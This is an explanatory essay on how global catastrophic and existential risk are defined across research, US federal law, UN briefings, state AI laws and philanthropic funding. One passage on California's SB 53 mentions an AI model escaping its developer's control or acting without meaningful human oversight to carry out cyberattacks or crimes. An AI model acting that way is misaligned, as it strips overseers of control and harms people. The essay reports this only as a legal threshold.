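| Global resilience and food security | How to feed people if the sky darkens or electricity fails worldwide, for example with protein from microbes |
| Risk management and mitigation | Crises that spread through supply chains and other networks |
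| Reasoning and risk | Errors of judgement, such as neglecting dangers that nobody has experienced |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Engineered organisms and what they might make possible, but seldom catastrophe itself |

The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, an average increase of about 23 per cent a year. Some of the 150 mention a relevant term only in passing, but a separate, hand-checked bibliography shows a similar rise. The number of documents fell in 2020, when only the pandemics cluster grew, probably because researchers switched from other subjects to COVID-19.

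Research on foundations and governance dominated the field until about 2010. Substantial work on food security began in 2015, and about a quarter of each year's documents are now about artificial intelligence.

### What the search misses

"Global catastrophic risk" works well as a search term because hardly anyone uses it outside this field. "Existential risk" returns a lot of unrelated work, since writers also use it for threats to one person or one industry. Even in the pandemics cluster, most authors use it to mean only that a disease is very dangerous.

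Jehn's search also misses relevant research that contains neither phrase, including a study he co-wrote on how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war. Many artificial intelligence safety researchers publish on internet forums that OpenAlex does not cover.

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although it is one of the oldest subjects in the study of catastrophe. Researchers have worked on it since 1945, so they had their own literature to cite long before either term came into use. The data omit works such as Xia and colleagues' study of famine after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. They also include almost nothing on asteroids or the collapse of ecosystems.

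Jehn and colleagues call the lack of attention to nuclear war "especially striking", but their method shows only that people who study nuclear war and people who write about global catastrophic risk seldom cite the same works, which doesn't establish that researchers neglect nuclear war. Similarly, artificial intelligence has a large share because many people who worry about it learned to do so from Bostrom and use his vocabulary.

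### The people and their institutions

Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most documents in the ten clusters. Denkenberger, an engineer, co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a nonprofit that studies how to feed everyone after a catastrophe. Many of the other most active authors have worked at Baum's institute, Denkenberger's nonprofit, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk or the Future of Humanity Institute.

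A few people write most of the documents on foundations and on food security, while the work in the other clusters is spread across more authors. The most prolific authors aren't necessarily the most influential. The most cited works include Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book he edited with Ćirković, and Ord's *The Precipice*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of advanced AI, has more citations than any of these.

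Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom write about 60 per cent of the publications. A substantial number also come from Germany, Australia and Canada, and very few authors live outside the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Someone in Nigeria or Indonesia who wants to enter the field will probably find no employer or conference nearby.

About 75 per cent of the authors are men, as are all ten of the most prolific. The share of men is about 85 per cent in food security, while pandemics and biotechnology are closest to even. The figures are approximate because a program inferred each author's gender from their first name, but errors are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Jehn and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the field's origins in philosophy and in technical subjects where men were already the majority.

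They recommend mentoring, regional research centres and more conferences outside the two main countries. They also suggest an open-access journal, since no existing one covers the whole field, though they admit the field may be too small for one or may do better publishing in other fields' journals. Two of the nine authors, Luke Kemp and Lalitha Sundaram, had already criticised the field in print, and Open Philanthropy, one of its main funders, paid for the work. The authors published their data and code, so the counts are easy to check.

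OpenAlex doesn't record which institute within a university an author belongs to, so its data can't show how much the field lost when the Future of Humanity Institute closed. Oxford set up the institute in 2005 for three years, and it lasted nineteen. In its closing statement, the institute described "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which it was part of. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

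Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, described a "gradual suffocation" by the faculty in a final report, according to Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. He compared the institute to a fish that had outgrown its hole in the reef, and thought that an organisation has to adapt its relations with its surroundings as it grows. The university called the decision to close the institute difficult and praised its work, but did not explain its reasons in detail, so the public account comes mainly from one side.

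In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough calls it one of the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world. The institute had tried to shield its researchers from ordinary academic pressures, which may have made it fit awkwardly in a philosophy faculty. Former members now work on the same questions elsewhere. Baum's institute shrank to a core team of one soon afterwards, so the field now depends more on Cambridge and on Denkenberger's alliance.

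### The "techno-utopian approach"

Zoe Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they wrote the field's best-known internal criticism. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that its founding texts share a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable to create beings with longer and richer lives than people have now.
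- Total utilitarianism is the view that people should bring about as much well-being as possible, no matter who enjoys it or when.
- Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever is expected to be best for the far future.

Cremer and Kemp accept that few authors hold all of these views in pure form. As evidence of the approach's influence, they report that Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers together had 1,046 citations by May 2021, while a 2018 paper with an alternative framework had 24. The older papers had had much longer to collect citations. People also cite a definition without sharing its author's moral views, and Jehn and colleagues think that newer parts of the field cite the founding texts largely for their definitions. Cremer and Kemp would answer that adopting the definitions also brings in the moral views.

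### Objections to the definitions

In both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, the tragedy of an existential catastrophe is the loss of a valuable future. Cremer and Kemp object that this leaves out the suffering and death of living people. Ord also proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object to this order because people can't tell what threatens their potential until they have some idea of what it is.

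Ord can reply that people needn't agree on the best future to avoid outcomes that would rule out nearly all the good ones. Cremer and Kemp accept this for extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid, but not for much else. They ask why a future without industry would be a disaster for someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality. When the paper appeared, one reader answered that nearly half of all children died young in societies without industry, which is bad on most moral views.

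They also complain that the definitions are too vague for two analysts to apply in the same way, because nobody says how much potential must be lost or how certain the loss must be. Greaves has since suggested a threshold for the amount, 90 or 50 per cent of what extinction would destroy, but analysts would still have to agree on what makes a future valuable.

Cremer and Kemp would therefore divide the subject into four parts: the causes of global catastrophes, the causes of human extinction, whether extinction is bad, and which kinds of society are good. Scientists would study the first two and philosophers the last two. This would prevent some confusion. For example, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and journalists repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction.

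### Objections to the methods

Cremer and Kemp think that much of the field treats risk as a list of hazards and asks whether each could kill everyone. Researchers on disasters and climate change also study exposure, vulnerability and the harm responses may do. Cremer and Kemp think that searching for a single deadly hazard favours speculative dangers such as artificial intelligence, because nobody has enough data to rule them out. They point out that Ord himself called the case for AI risk the most speculative in his book.

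But a lack of data doesn't show that a danger is small. In 1944, nobody had a record of nuclear war to study. Cremer and Kemp wrote a year before ChatGPT appeared, when there was far less evidence about what AI systems can do. Their objection to treating hazards separately has held up better, and more recent work, such as Arnscheidt and colleagues' paper on systemic risk, largely addresses it.

They also doubt that anyone can separate existential risks from other global catastrophic risks, since economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead. This is a good reason to distrust a sharp distinction between the two, but rough comparisons are still possible. A pandemic that kills 99 per cent of people is plainly more likely to end in extinction than one that kills 1 per cent.

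Critics also say that researchers assume nobody can stop a technology. Bostrom and Ord prefer to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, which the field calls differential technological development. Cremer and Kemp ask why this would be easier than a simple ban. They cite the 1976 convention against changing the environment for hostile purposes as a successful ban. It followed American attempts to prolong the monsoon over enemy supply routes in Vietnam, and research on such weapons seems to have declined afterwards.

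Governments gave up little by signing that convention, because nobody had shown that weather weapons were much use. They would find it far harder to give up a technology that promised wealth and military power. A ban is also one way of slowing a dangerous technology, so the two policies overlap. The charge is now out of date, because in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the field's main organisations, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.

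### Whose values

Cremer and Kemp think most people would reject the techno-utopian approach. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 per cent were men.

They argue that nobody knows which moral view is right, so it is dangerous to let a small and unusual group choose one for everyone. They don't claim that a belief is false because few people hold it.

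The philosophers' survey is weak support for this, because no theory did well in it. Deontology, the view that some actions are wrong whatever their results, led the other named theories with only about 26 per cent. Defenders of the field have also pointed out that the majority has often been badly wrong, for instance about slavery, and that reformers such as Jeremy Bentham were right to ignore it. The comparison is imperfect because most such reformers wanted to give other people more freedom, whereas somebody who is wrong about the far future may ask living people to make sacrifices for nothing.

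Some evidence also suggests that people with other values support much of the practical work. Baum's survey of protective measures found that most can be justified without appealing to the far future. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, and deny only that those theories support strong longtermism. If so, the dispute matters most for measures with large costs now and benefits only in the distant future.

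### Power and emergency measures

Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist because its members cluster in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, depend on a few very rich donors, and increasingly advise governments. In a revised version of their paper in Beard and Hobson's anthology, they also argue that the approach suits elites who themselves add to existential risk.

Cremer and Kemp fear what governments might do with the field's ideas. Politicians often use emergencies to take powers that they later keep, and human extinction would be the greatest emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and American mass surveillance later relied on it. Fear of sudden nuclear attack led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear strike. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments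 had more emergency powers available, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This correlation doesn't show that the powers caused the deaths, because weak governments might both write such powers into law and handle disasters badly.

Cremer and Kemp's main example from the field is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019. He suggested that some future invention might make it easy for almost anyone to destroy civilization. In that case, he wrote, only intensive policing and worldwide surveillance might prevent disaster, perhaps with everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp describe this as an argument that such a system is needed.

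Bostrom's defenders correctly reply that he made the argument only for a world where the hypothesis is true, said he was unsure whether it is, and discussed at length how a tyrant could abuse the system. Cremer and Kemp are also right that he published the argument in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, and that an official who wants more surveillance may not repeat his caveats. The field had already considered tyranny, since the 2008 book has a chapter on totalitarianism.

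As a safeguard, Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge the field's policy proposals after hearing evidence and deliberating. They argue that varied groups make better decisions, that democracies prevent famines, and that voters won't accept a catastrophe likely to kill many of them. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have also recommended stronger action than governments were taking.

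One objection is that future people can't attend an assembly or vote, and present voters have much weaker reasons to prevent a catastrophe two centuries from now than one in their own lifetimes. Another objection is that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also consists of unrepresentative experts, and few people want to replace it with an assembly. But governments approve the panel's summaries line by line and make the decisions, which is closer to what Cremer and Kemp are asking for. Assemblies seem better suited to deciding which risks are worth taking than to estimating how likely those risks are.

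Cremer later said that senior researchers had urged her and Kemp not to publish, for fear of offending funders. Several grantmakers replied publicly that they would not hold such criticism against anyone.

### Other proposals from inside the field

In 2022, Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and SJ Beard set out seven questions that the field has to answer to help protect humanity. The questions concern its priorities, possible harms, approaches, coherence, impact, diversity and communication. Some of these aims conflict, because researchers in a more diverse field will probably disagree more about methods and values, which makes it harder for the field to be coherent or to give officials a clear message.

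In their history of the field, Beard and Torres describe three waves of research. Transhumanists such as Bostrom led the first. The second grew out of effective altruism and longtermism. In the third, which was still emerging when they wrote, researchers hold a wider range of moral views, study catastrophes short of extinction, and focus more on how dangers interact. On this account, Cremer and Kemp's description fits the first two waves better than the third.

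Jehn and colleagues' clusters show that the range of subjects has widened, as Beard and Torres would expect. The clusters can't show whether values have changed too, because two papers can share most of their references but be based on different moral views.

### Whether "global catastrophic risk" is a more neutral term

Jehn and colleagues recommend "global catastrophic risk" as the name for the whole field, with "existential risk" for its most extreme cases, mainly because the wider term makes research easier to find. They also call the usual definition of existential risk, as a loss of humanity's potential, "ideologically idiosyncratic", which suggests that the wider term involves fewer moral assumptions.

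Some definitions of global catastrophic risk avoid the disputes over values that surround "existential risk". Anyone who thinks it bad for a tenth of humanity to die can accept a definition based on that number, without any opinion about posthumans or the value of people not yet born. Bostrom and Ćirković's original wording, "serious damage to human well-being", requires a view of what well-being is, and people disagree about that. The definitions that Baum's institute and Open Philanthropy have used require a judgement about permanent harm to humanity's future, which is most of what critics dislike in "existential risk".

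The term "existential risk" can also be fairly neutral. If it means only the risk of human extinction, whether the event has happened is a matter of fact. Torres's definition for the public, extinction or the collapse of civilization, doesn't require a theory of humanity's potential either. The moral assumptions come mostly from the word "potential", which an author can leave out when defining either existential risk or global catastrophic risk.

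Even a simple death count involves a choice about what matters, because it leaves out animals and gives sudden deaths a special status. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so it would take nearly 1,400 years to kill a tenth of the people now alive, and no definition with a five-year limit would include it. Someone who thinks malaria deserves the money more is disagreeing about values, whichever of the two terms the researchers use.

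## The term in law and government

The United States put both "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" into federal law in December 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence bill. Researchers can work together without agreeing on what counts as a catastrophe, but the definition in a law has practical effects because it helps determine what officials must do.

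### The US act of 2022

Senators from both parties had introduced the bill that June. According to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), it would have required the president to set up a committee of government agencies, and it covered events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilization. The version that became law leaves out "destroy", which probably makes no difference, since anything that destroyed civilization would also significantly harm it. It also drops the committee and gives the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs disaster relief.

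The U.S. Code now defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk as the possibility of "an outcome that would result in human extinction". Neither definition specifies a number of deaths.

The first definition resembles Bostrom and Ćirković's from 2008, but it concerns civilization rather than human well-being. The second is much narrower than Bostrom's because it leaves out permanent losses short of extinction. American law would therefore treat the danger of an endless worldwide dictatorship as a global catastrophic risk at most. The narrow wording means officials don't have to decide what humanity's potential is, and they lose little by it because the assessment has to cover both kinds of risk.

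Two other definitions in the act cover much less severe events. A "global catastrophic and existential threat" is one that may cause significant harm to civilization or the systemic failure of critical infrastructure. American law defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to the United States, so read literally, the definition would include a hazard that could destroy only the American power grid. A "catastrophic incident" is any disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area". Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,200 people in 2005, would surely qualify.

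The act required the secretary to send Congress an assessment within a year, and requires another every ten years after that. Each one must include:

- expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
- analyses of the most worrying threats, with separate estimates for each where this is feasible and credible
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
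- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years, and why
- an explanation of what limits the assessment, and proposals for doing it better

The secretary must also add an annex to each federal interagency disaster plan, containing a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophic incident. The U.S. Code requires the planners to assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are damaged or largely unable to function, and that the armed forces can't help much because they are fighting a war or are affected by the incident. These assumptions fit a nuclear war much better than a hurricane. FEMA then has a year to test the strategy in an exercise, and the secretary has another year to report the results to Congress.

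OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* lists five "mission areas" in American preparedness policy: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. The annex falls mostly under response and recovery. The act doesn't require anyone to make a nuclear war or a pandemic less likely, and it gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

### RAND's assessment

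The department assigned the first assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues reviewed unclassified research on the hazards that the act gives as examples in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). They took one example, "emerging technologies", to mean artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. Sundaram and Mani note in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that it is unclear how Congress chose the examples.

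Willis and colleagues read the statutory definition broadly, including harm that builds up slowly and damage to institutions and well-being as well as deaths. They considered a threshold of 10 million deaths but noted that cancer kills about that many people every year, and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. Because civilization continues despite these deaths, they concluded that such a threshold must be meant for new and sudden events. They kept the threshold as one measure among several.

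These are their main judgements:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Very little data or rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | Damage to a city about once in 100 years, to a country once in 100,000, to the whole world once in 10 million | A geological record of past impacts, and astronomical observations | Steady or falling |
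| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Rising |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; more than 4°C less than 1 per cent | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Rising |
| Pandemics | Human behaviour makes them more likely, while science may make them less severe | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered germs | Rising |
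| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that such eruptions happen, poor on when, where and with what global effects | Steady or falling |

They concluded that human activity has been raising overall global catastrophic risk and will probably continue to raise it over the coming decade. They named four influences on the risk: technological change, the maturity of international governance, failures of human development that make societies unstable, and interactions among the hazards. Artificial intelligence, for example, could make nuclear war or a pandemic more likely.

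This conclusion is an expert reading of the literature, not a measurement. The act calls for estimates of cumulative risk, but the summary of the assessment has no combined figure, and the chapter on methods includes a section titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". That choice is reasonable given the evidence, because an estimate for nuclear war that ranges from negligible to more than 80 per cent would obscure the contribution of every other hazard to the total. But without a total, Congress can't tell how large the overall risk is or use the assessment to decide how to divide spending among hazards.

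Willis and colleagues instead recommend that governments make detailed plans for hazards where the evidence is adequate, and pay for research where it is not. They list possible precautions for each hazard, including a pause in the development of artificial intelligence until safety protocols exist, stockpiles of food and medicine for a nuclear war, and faster development of vaccines and drugs. They know of no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting. They found plans for response and recovery inapplicable to artificial intelligence, because nobody knows what form the disaster would take.

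### What the government has done since

The secretary had until 23 December 2023 to send Congress the first assessment. The department published it in late October 2024, about ten months after the deadline (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). RAND researchers wrote the assessment, and it carries the usual disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the department's views.

By October 2026 there was no public sign that the department had added the annex to its disaster plans. The act sets no deadline for adding it. FEMA has a year to hold the exercise once the annex exists, and the secretary has a year to report after the exercise, so the department can leave all three undone without missing a deadline. Congress has not removed the duty, which was still in the April 2026 text of the U.S. Code section *Enhanced catastrophic incident annex*. The next full assessment is due in December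 2033.

FEMA has rehearsed for one of the six hazards by running five exercises with NASA on how the United States would respond to an approaching asteroid. Willis and colleagues found that the evidence on asteroids was among the best for the six hazards, and they found no increase in the risk.

### Hazards with escalation potential

In 2021 the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, called for an effort to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. Two years later the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, published a briefing on the subject with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The Simon Institute, a Swiss think tank, paid for the survey behind the briefing.

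Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, started from a list of 302 hazards that the UN office and the council had already drawn up for disaster managers. They asked specialists which of these could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and used 254 responses. All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict thought it could. Opinion on flash floods was split, with 38 in favour and 39 against. The ten hazards with the most agreement were:

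- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure failure, and attacks on or through internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict, and the environmental damage it causes

The respondents also named two dangers missing from the list of 302: climate change and artificial intelligence. Stauffer and colleagues treat these as processes that can create or worsen many other hazards.

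The phrase "escalation potential" suits people who already think in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, such as disaster managers. They plan for outbreaks and power failures, but seldom for "the end of civilization". In this view, a catastrophe is an ordinary hazard that grows because people are exposed to it and poorly protected. Managers can then look for actions that slow or stop the growth, which Stauffer and colleagues call circuit-breakers. One example is a power grid that isolates a local fault. This approach doesn't depend on any view about future generations, and the same measures help in smaller disasters.

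The drawback is that the list mixes hazards of very different scales. Stauffer and colleagues describe how algal blooms poison seafood, kill fish and ruin fish farmers, but they do not explain how blooms could kill a tenth of humanity. Their method makes such entries likely because it ranks hazards by how much respondents agreed, not by how bad the result would be, and a hazard needed only five responses to be eligible. The past disasters they use to illustrate government failures are also far smaller than the ones they warn about. The Ebola outbreak in West Africa, their example of poor preparation for exponential growth, killed just over 11,000 people.

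Stauffer and colleagues define global catastrophic risk by widening the Johns Hopkins definition of biological catastrophe to cover any disaster beyond the combined control of governments and companies. They add that the disaster could kill at least 10 per cent of humanity or alter humanity's future course, but with recovery still possible. They define existential risks as those that could cause extinction or an irreversible collapse of society worldwide. The two categories are separate because only the first allows for recovery, whereas most authors treat existential risk as the extreme end of global catastrophic risk.

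Willis and colleagues cite a paper submitted to the same UN office that sets the threshold for global catastrophic risk at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. This threshold is less than an eightieth of the one in the briefing.

### Who is responsible

Sundaram and Mani wrote the background review for the briefing but did not publish it until May 2025. Their review shows how hard the definitions are to use consistently. They describe existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, then adopt a working definition under which global catastrophic risks are less severe than existential ones. They call the 10-million definition the most widely used in the field, and later call the 10 per cent threshold the predominant one. They also write that the Black Death may have killed more than half of the world's population, but that share is roughly the high estimate for Europe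 alone.

Their survey of governance is more useful. Governments have mostly made rules for one hazard at a time, and seldom for the vulnerabilities that turn a hazard into a catastrophe:

| Hazard | Main arrangements | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A convention in force since 1975, which bans them | No system for checking that countries comply |
| Natural pandemics | The World Health Organization can declare an international emergency | Its recommendations don't bind governments, and many have applied its binding health regulations only in part |
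| Nuclear war | The 1968 non-proliferation treaty, arms control agreements and regional nuclear-free zones | The Security Council has never enforced the nuclear powers' promise to disarm, and five of those powers hold vetoes there |
| Asteroids | A warning network and a group of space agencies that plans missions | Lawyers still have to work out which devices international law allows in space |

The asteroid system was tested after astronomers found the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late 2024. Its chance of hitting the Earth rose above 1 per cent, the agreed threshold for a warning, so the warning network informed governments and organised further observations, which ruled out the danger within months. The asteroid was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to cause a global catastrophe. The system worked because everyone knew in advance what threshold would trigger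 it and who would then act.

For most of the other dangers, Sundaram and Mani think it is almost impossible to say with certainty who would be responsible, since no such catastrophe has happened. In smaller disasters, national governments are mainly responsible, and during COVID-19 most of them acted more or less independently.

### "Catastrophic risk" in AI law

Recent American laws on artificial intelligence are much clearer about who has to do what, but they deal with far smaller events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute materially to one of two results in a single incident:

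- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than a billion dollars of damage to property

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

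The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 uses the term "critical harm". It defines this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least a billion dollars of damage, through weapons of the same kinds or through conduct by a model that would be a serious crime if a person did it. She signed it after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

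These are the thresholds side by side:

| Text | Term | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100, including serious injuries | At least $1 billion |
| US act of 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | No number | No number |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | Global catastrophe | 10 million (a clear example) | $10 trillion (a clear example) |
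| Stauffer and colleagues, 2023 | Global catastrophic risk | 10 per cent of humanity, or about 830 million | No number |

Ten million deaths is 200,000 times California's threshold and 100,000 times New York's. For damage, the ratio is 10,000 for both states. Both states' thresholds are also well below 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, which Bostrom and Ćirković gave as a clear example of a disaster too small to be a global catastrophe.

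Legislators in California and New York had good reasons to set such low thresholds. Neither law's definition includes the word "global", and most people would call 50 deaths in one incident a catastrophe. A court can establish whether an incident killed or injured 51 people, but would struggle to decide whether it was a "setback to civilization". Most importantly, a developer that had to prepare only for incidents with 10 million deaths could ignore nearly every warning sign, because the failure that lets a model help somebody poison a train station may also let it help somebody start a pandemic.

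### What follows from the difference in scale

The size of the potential harm does not always determine which duties apply. In California, large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These duties are the same whether an incident could kill 60 people or 60 million. The federal act covers the larger event, but it gives duties to the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, not to the developer.

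Suppose somebody uses an AI model to engineer a virus that kills 20 million people. California's law would have required the developer to assess the risk beforehand, and the developer may have to report the incident afterwards. The World Health Organization would declare an emergency. If a government was behind the attack, another country could complain to the Security Council under the biological weapons convention. FEMA would try to feed and shelter Americans, with or without the annex. None of them has a legal duty to keep the overall probability of such a disaster below any particular level. An official who hears that the law already covers "catastrophic risk" could easily assume that somebody has this duty.

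Estimates are even easier to misread. If a developer put the chance of a catastrophic incident, as California defines it, at 2 per cent a year, a reader used to the 10 per cent threshold would take this as a 2 per cent chance of 830 million deaths.

Converting one figure into the other requires an assumption about how much rarer disasters become as they get larger. If the chance of exceeding a given number of deaths is inversely proportional to that number, the chance of more than 10 million deaths is 200,000 times lower than the chance of more than 50, or 1 in 10 million a year. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number, it is about 450 times lower, or roughly 1 in 22,000 a year. Nobody has the data to choose between these assumptions for artificial intelligence, so the original 2 per cent is of very little use for estimating the larger risk.

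The public might also make the opposite mistake. If several "catastrophic" incidents injured 60 people each and civilization carried on, people might conclude that warnings about catastrophe were exaggerated. Willis and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic on "psychic numbing", in which each further increase in a death toll produces a smaller response. Using the same adjective for 51 injuries and 830 million deaths makes it no easier for readers to tell them apart.

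Experts make such comparisons too. In 2022 Mani and Michael Cassidy put the chance of a very large volcanic eruption this century at 1 in 6, and argued that Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 was a severe underestimate. But their figure is for any eruption of magnitude 7 or more, while Ord's is for an eruption that destroys humanity's potential. Willis and colleagues' figure for a supereruption, which is larger than magnitude 7, is about 1 in 150 per century. All three figures could be right. If Ord's and Willis and colleagues' are, about 1 in 67 supereruptions would lead to an existential catastrophe. That proportion may be too low or too high, but it depends on what happens to people after the eruption, not on how often volcanoes erupt.

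## How names affect recruitment and funding

Unlike a legislature, which has to define its terms, a charitable funder can name a programme "global catastrophic risks" and leave applicants, donors and its own staff to work out which projects belong there. Several funders and charities have changed such names since 2021, and people in the field disagree about whether the changes matter.

A name affects recruitment or funding if, with the same money, staff and opinions, a different name would have led different people to join the field or different projects to receive grants. A change in grants after a renaming isn't enough to show this. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the other name, so the evidence has to come from experiments and from checking what else changed at the time.

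### Four ways a name could have an effect

A name could affect recruitment or funding in at least four ways:

- It sets what a budget covers. The staff of an AI fund will turn down a study of volcanoes, however good it is.
- People infer moral assumptions from it. A biologist who wants to prevent pandemics for the sake of people now alive may not apply to a programme named after longtermism.
- It ties the work to a movement's reputation, or loosens the tie. A scandal in effective altruism does more harm to a project with "effective altruism" in its name.
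- It determines whether work across several risks has a home. If every budget is for a single danger, nobody is responsible for paying someone to compare them.

Budgets can affect applicants who have never heard the programme's name, because staff apply the spending limits. Moral associations and reputation matter only if outsiders notice the name and care about it.

### Open Philanthropy's names up to 2023

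Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, became interested in global catastrophic risks when it was still a project inside GiveWell. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, raised the subject in *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks* (2013) in the context of his view that economic development is, on balance, very good for people.

In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013*, Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, said philanthropists seemed more interested in catastrophic risks than in existential ones. He knew of no major donor who gave to the area mainly for the sake of future generations. The wider term therefore suited the donors of the time. But Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* used the term for risks bad enough to affect humanity's very long-term course, so from early on the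 funder meant something close to existential risk.

The funder has changed the names of its programmes several times since, and finally its own:

| Date | Old name | New name | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Near-termism | Global Health and Wellbeing | The old name wrongly suggested that this work placed no value on future generations |
| 2023 | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks | AI and biological dangers could threaten many people in the near future |
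| October 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence | Navigating Transformative AI | The old name suggested opposition to technology and covered too little |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | The organisation now works with many donors |

In 2021 Open Philanthropy divided its work between two chief executives. Karnofsky kept the "longtermist" side, and Alexander Berger led the other. Berger's team gave more weight to evidence from track records, while Karnofsky's judged a grant by how much it raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future.

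The 2023 change partly restored an old name. According to Longterm Wiki's *Tampere University — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks (2019)*, a copy of a grant record, the funder gave a Finnish professor $15,000 within its "focus area of global catastrophic risks". He planned to spend it on speakers and events about existential risks.

By 2024, Open Philanthropy had renamed its field-building team from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", dropping two contested terms. The team supports people who work on these risks or might do so. By May 2025, Open Philanthropy counted more than 1,270 grants and $440 million under the new name.

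The team continued to fund effective altruism under its new name. Longterm Wiki's *Global Challenges Project — General Support* lists $687,589 in March 2023 for work that included a summer programme for leaders of effective altruism groups. The team also paid $1.5 million over two years for education about global catastrophic risks at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. The two professors in charge of the initiative taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". A student could have come to the same subject through "effective altruism", "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk".

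The portfolio's name is also a poor guide to its contents. In late 2023, the website that carried Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* listed four programmes under "Global Catastrophic Risks": biosecurity, forecasting, capacity building and AI. Nuclear war, climate change and asteroids had no programme of their own. The funder had chosen its causes before it chose the name, and someone with a proposal about nuclear winter could easily have read the name and expected more funding than was available.

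### What else changed around 2023

Showing that the 2023 renaming brought in more money would require separating its effect from those of three larger events: a fall in Open Philanthropy's assets, the collapse of FTX and a surge of interest in AI. Berger, by then the funder's sole chief executive, described all three in its review of that year.

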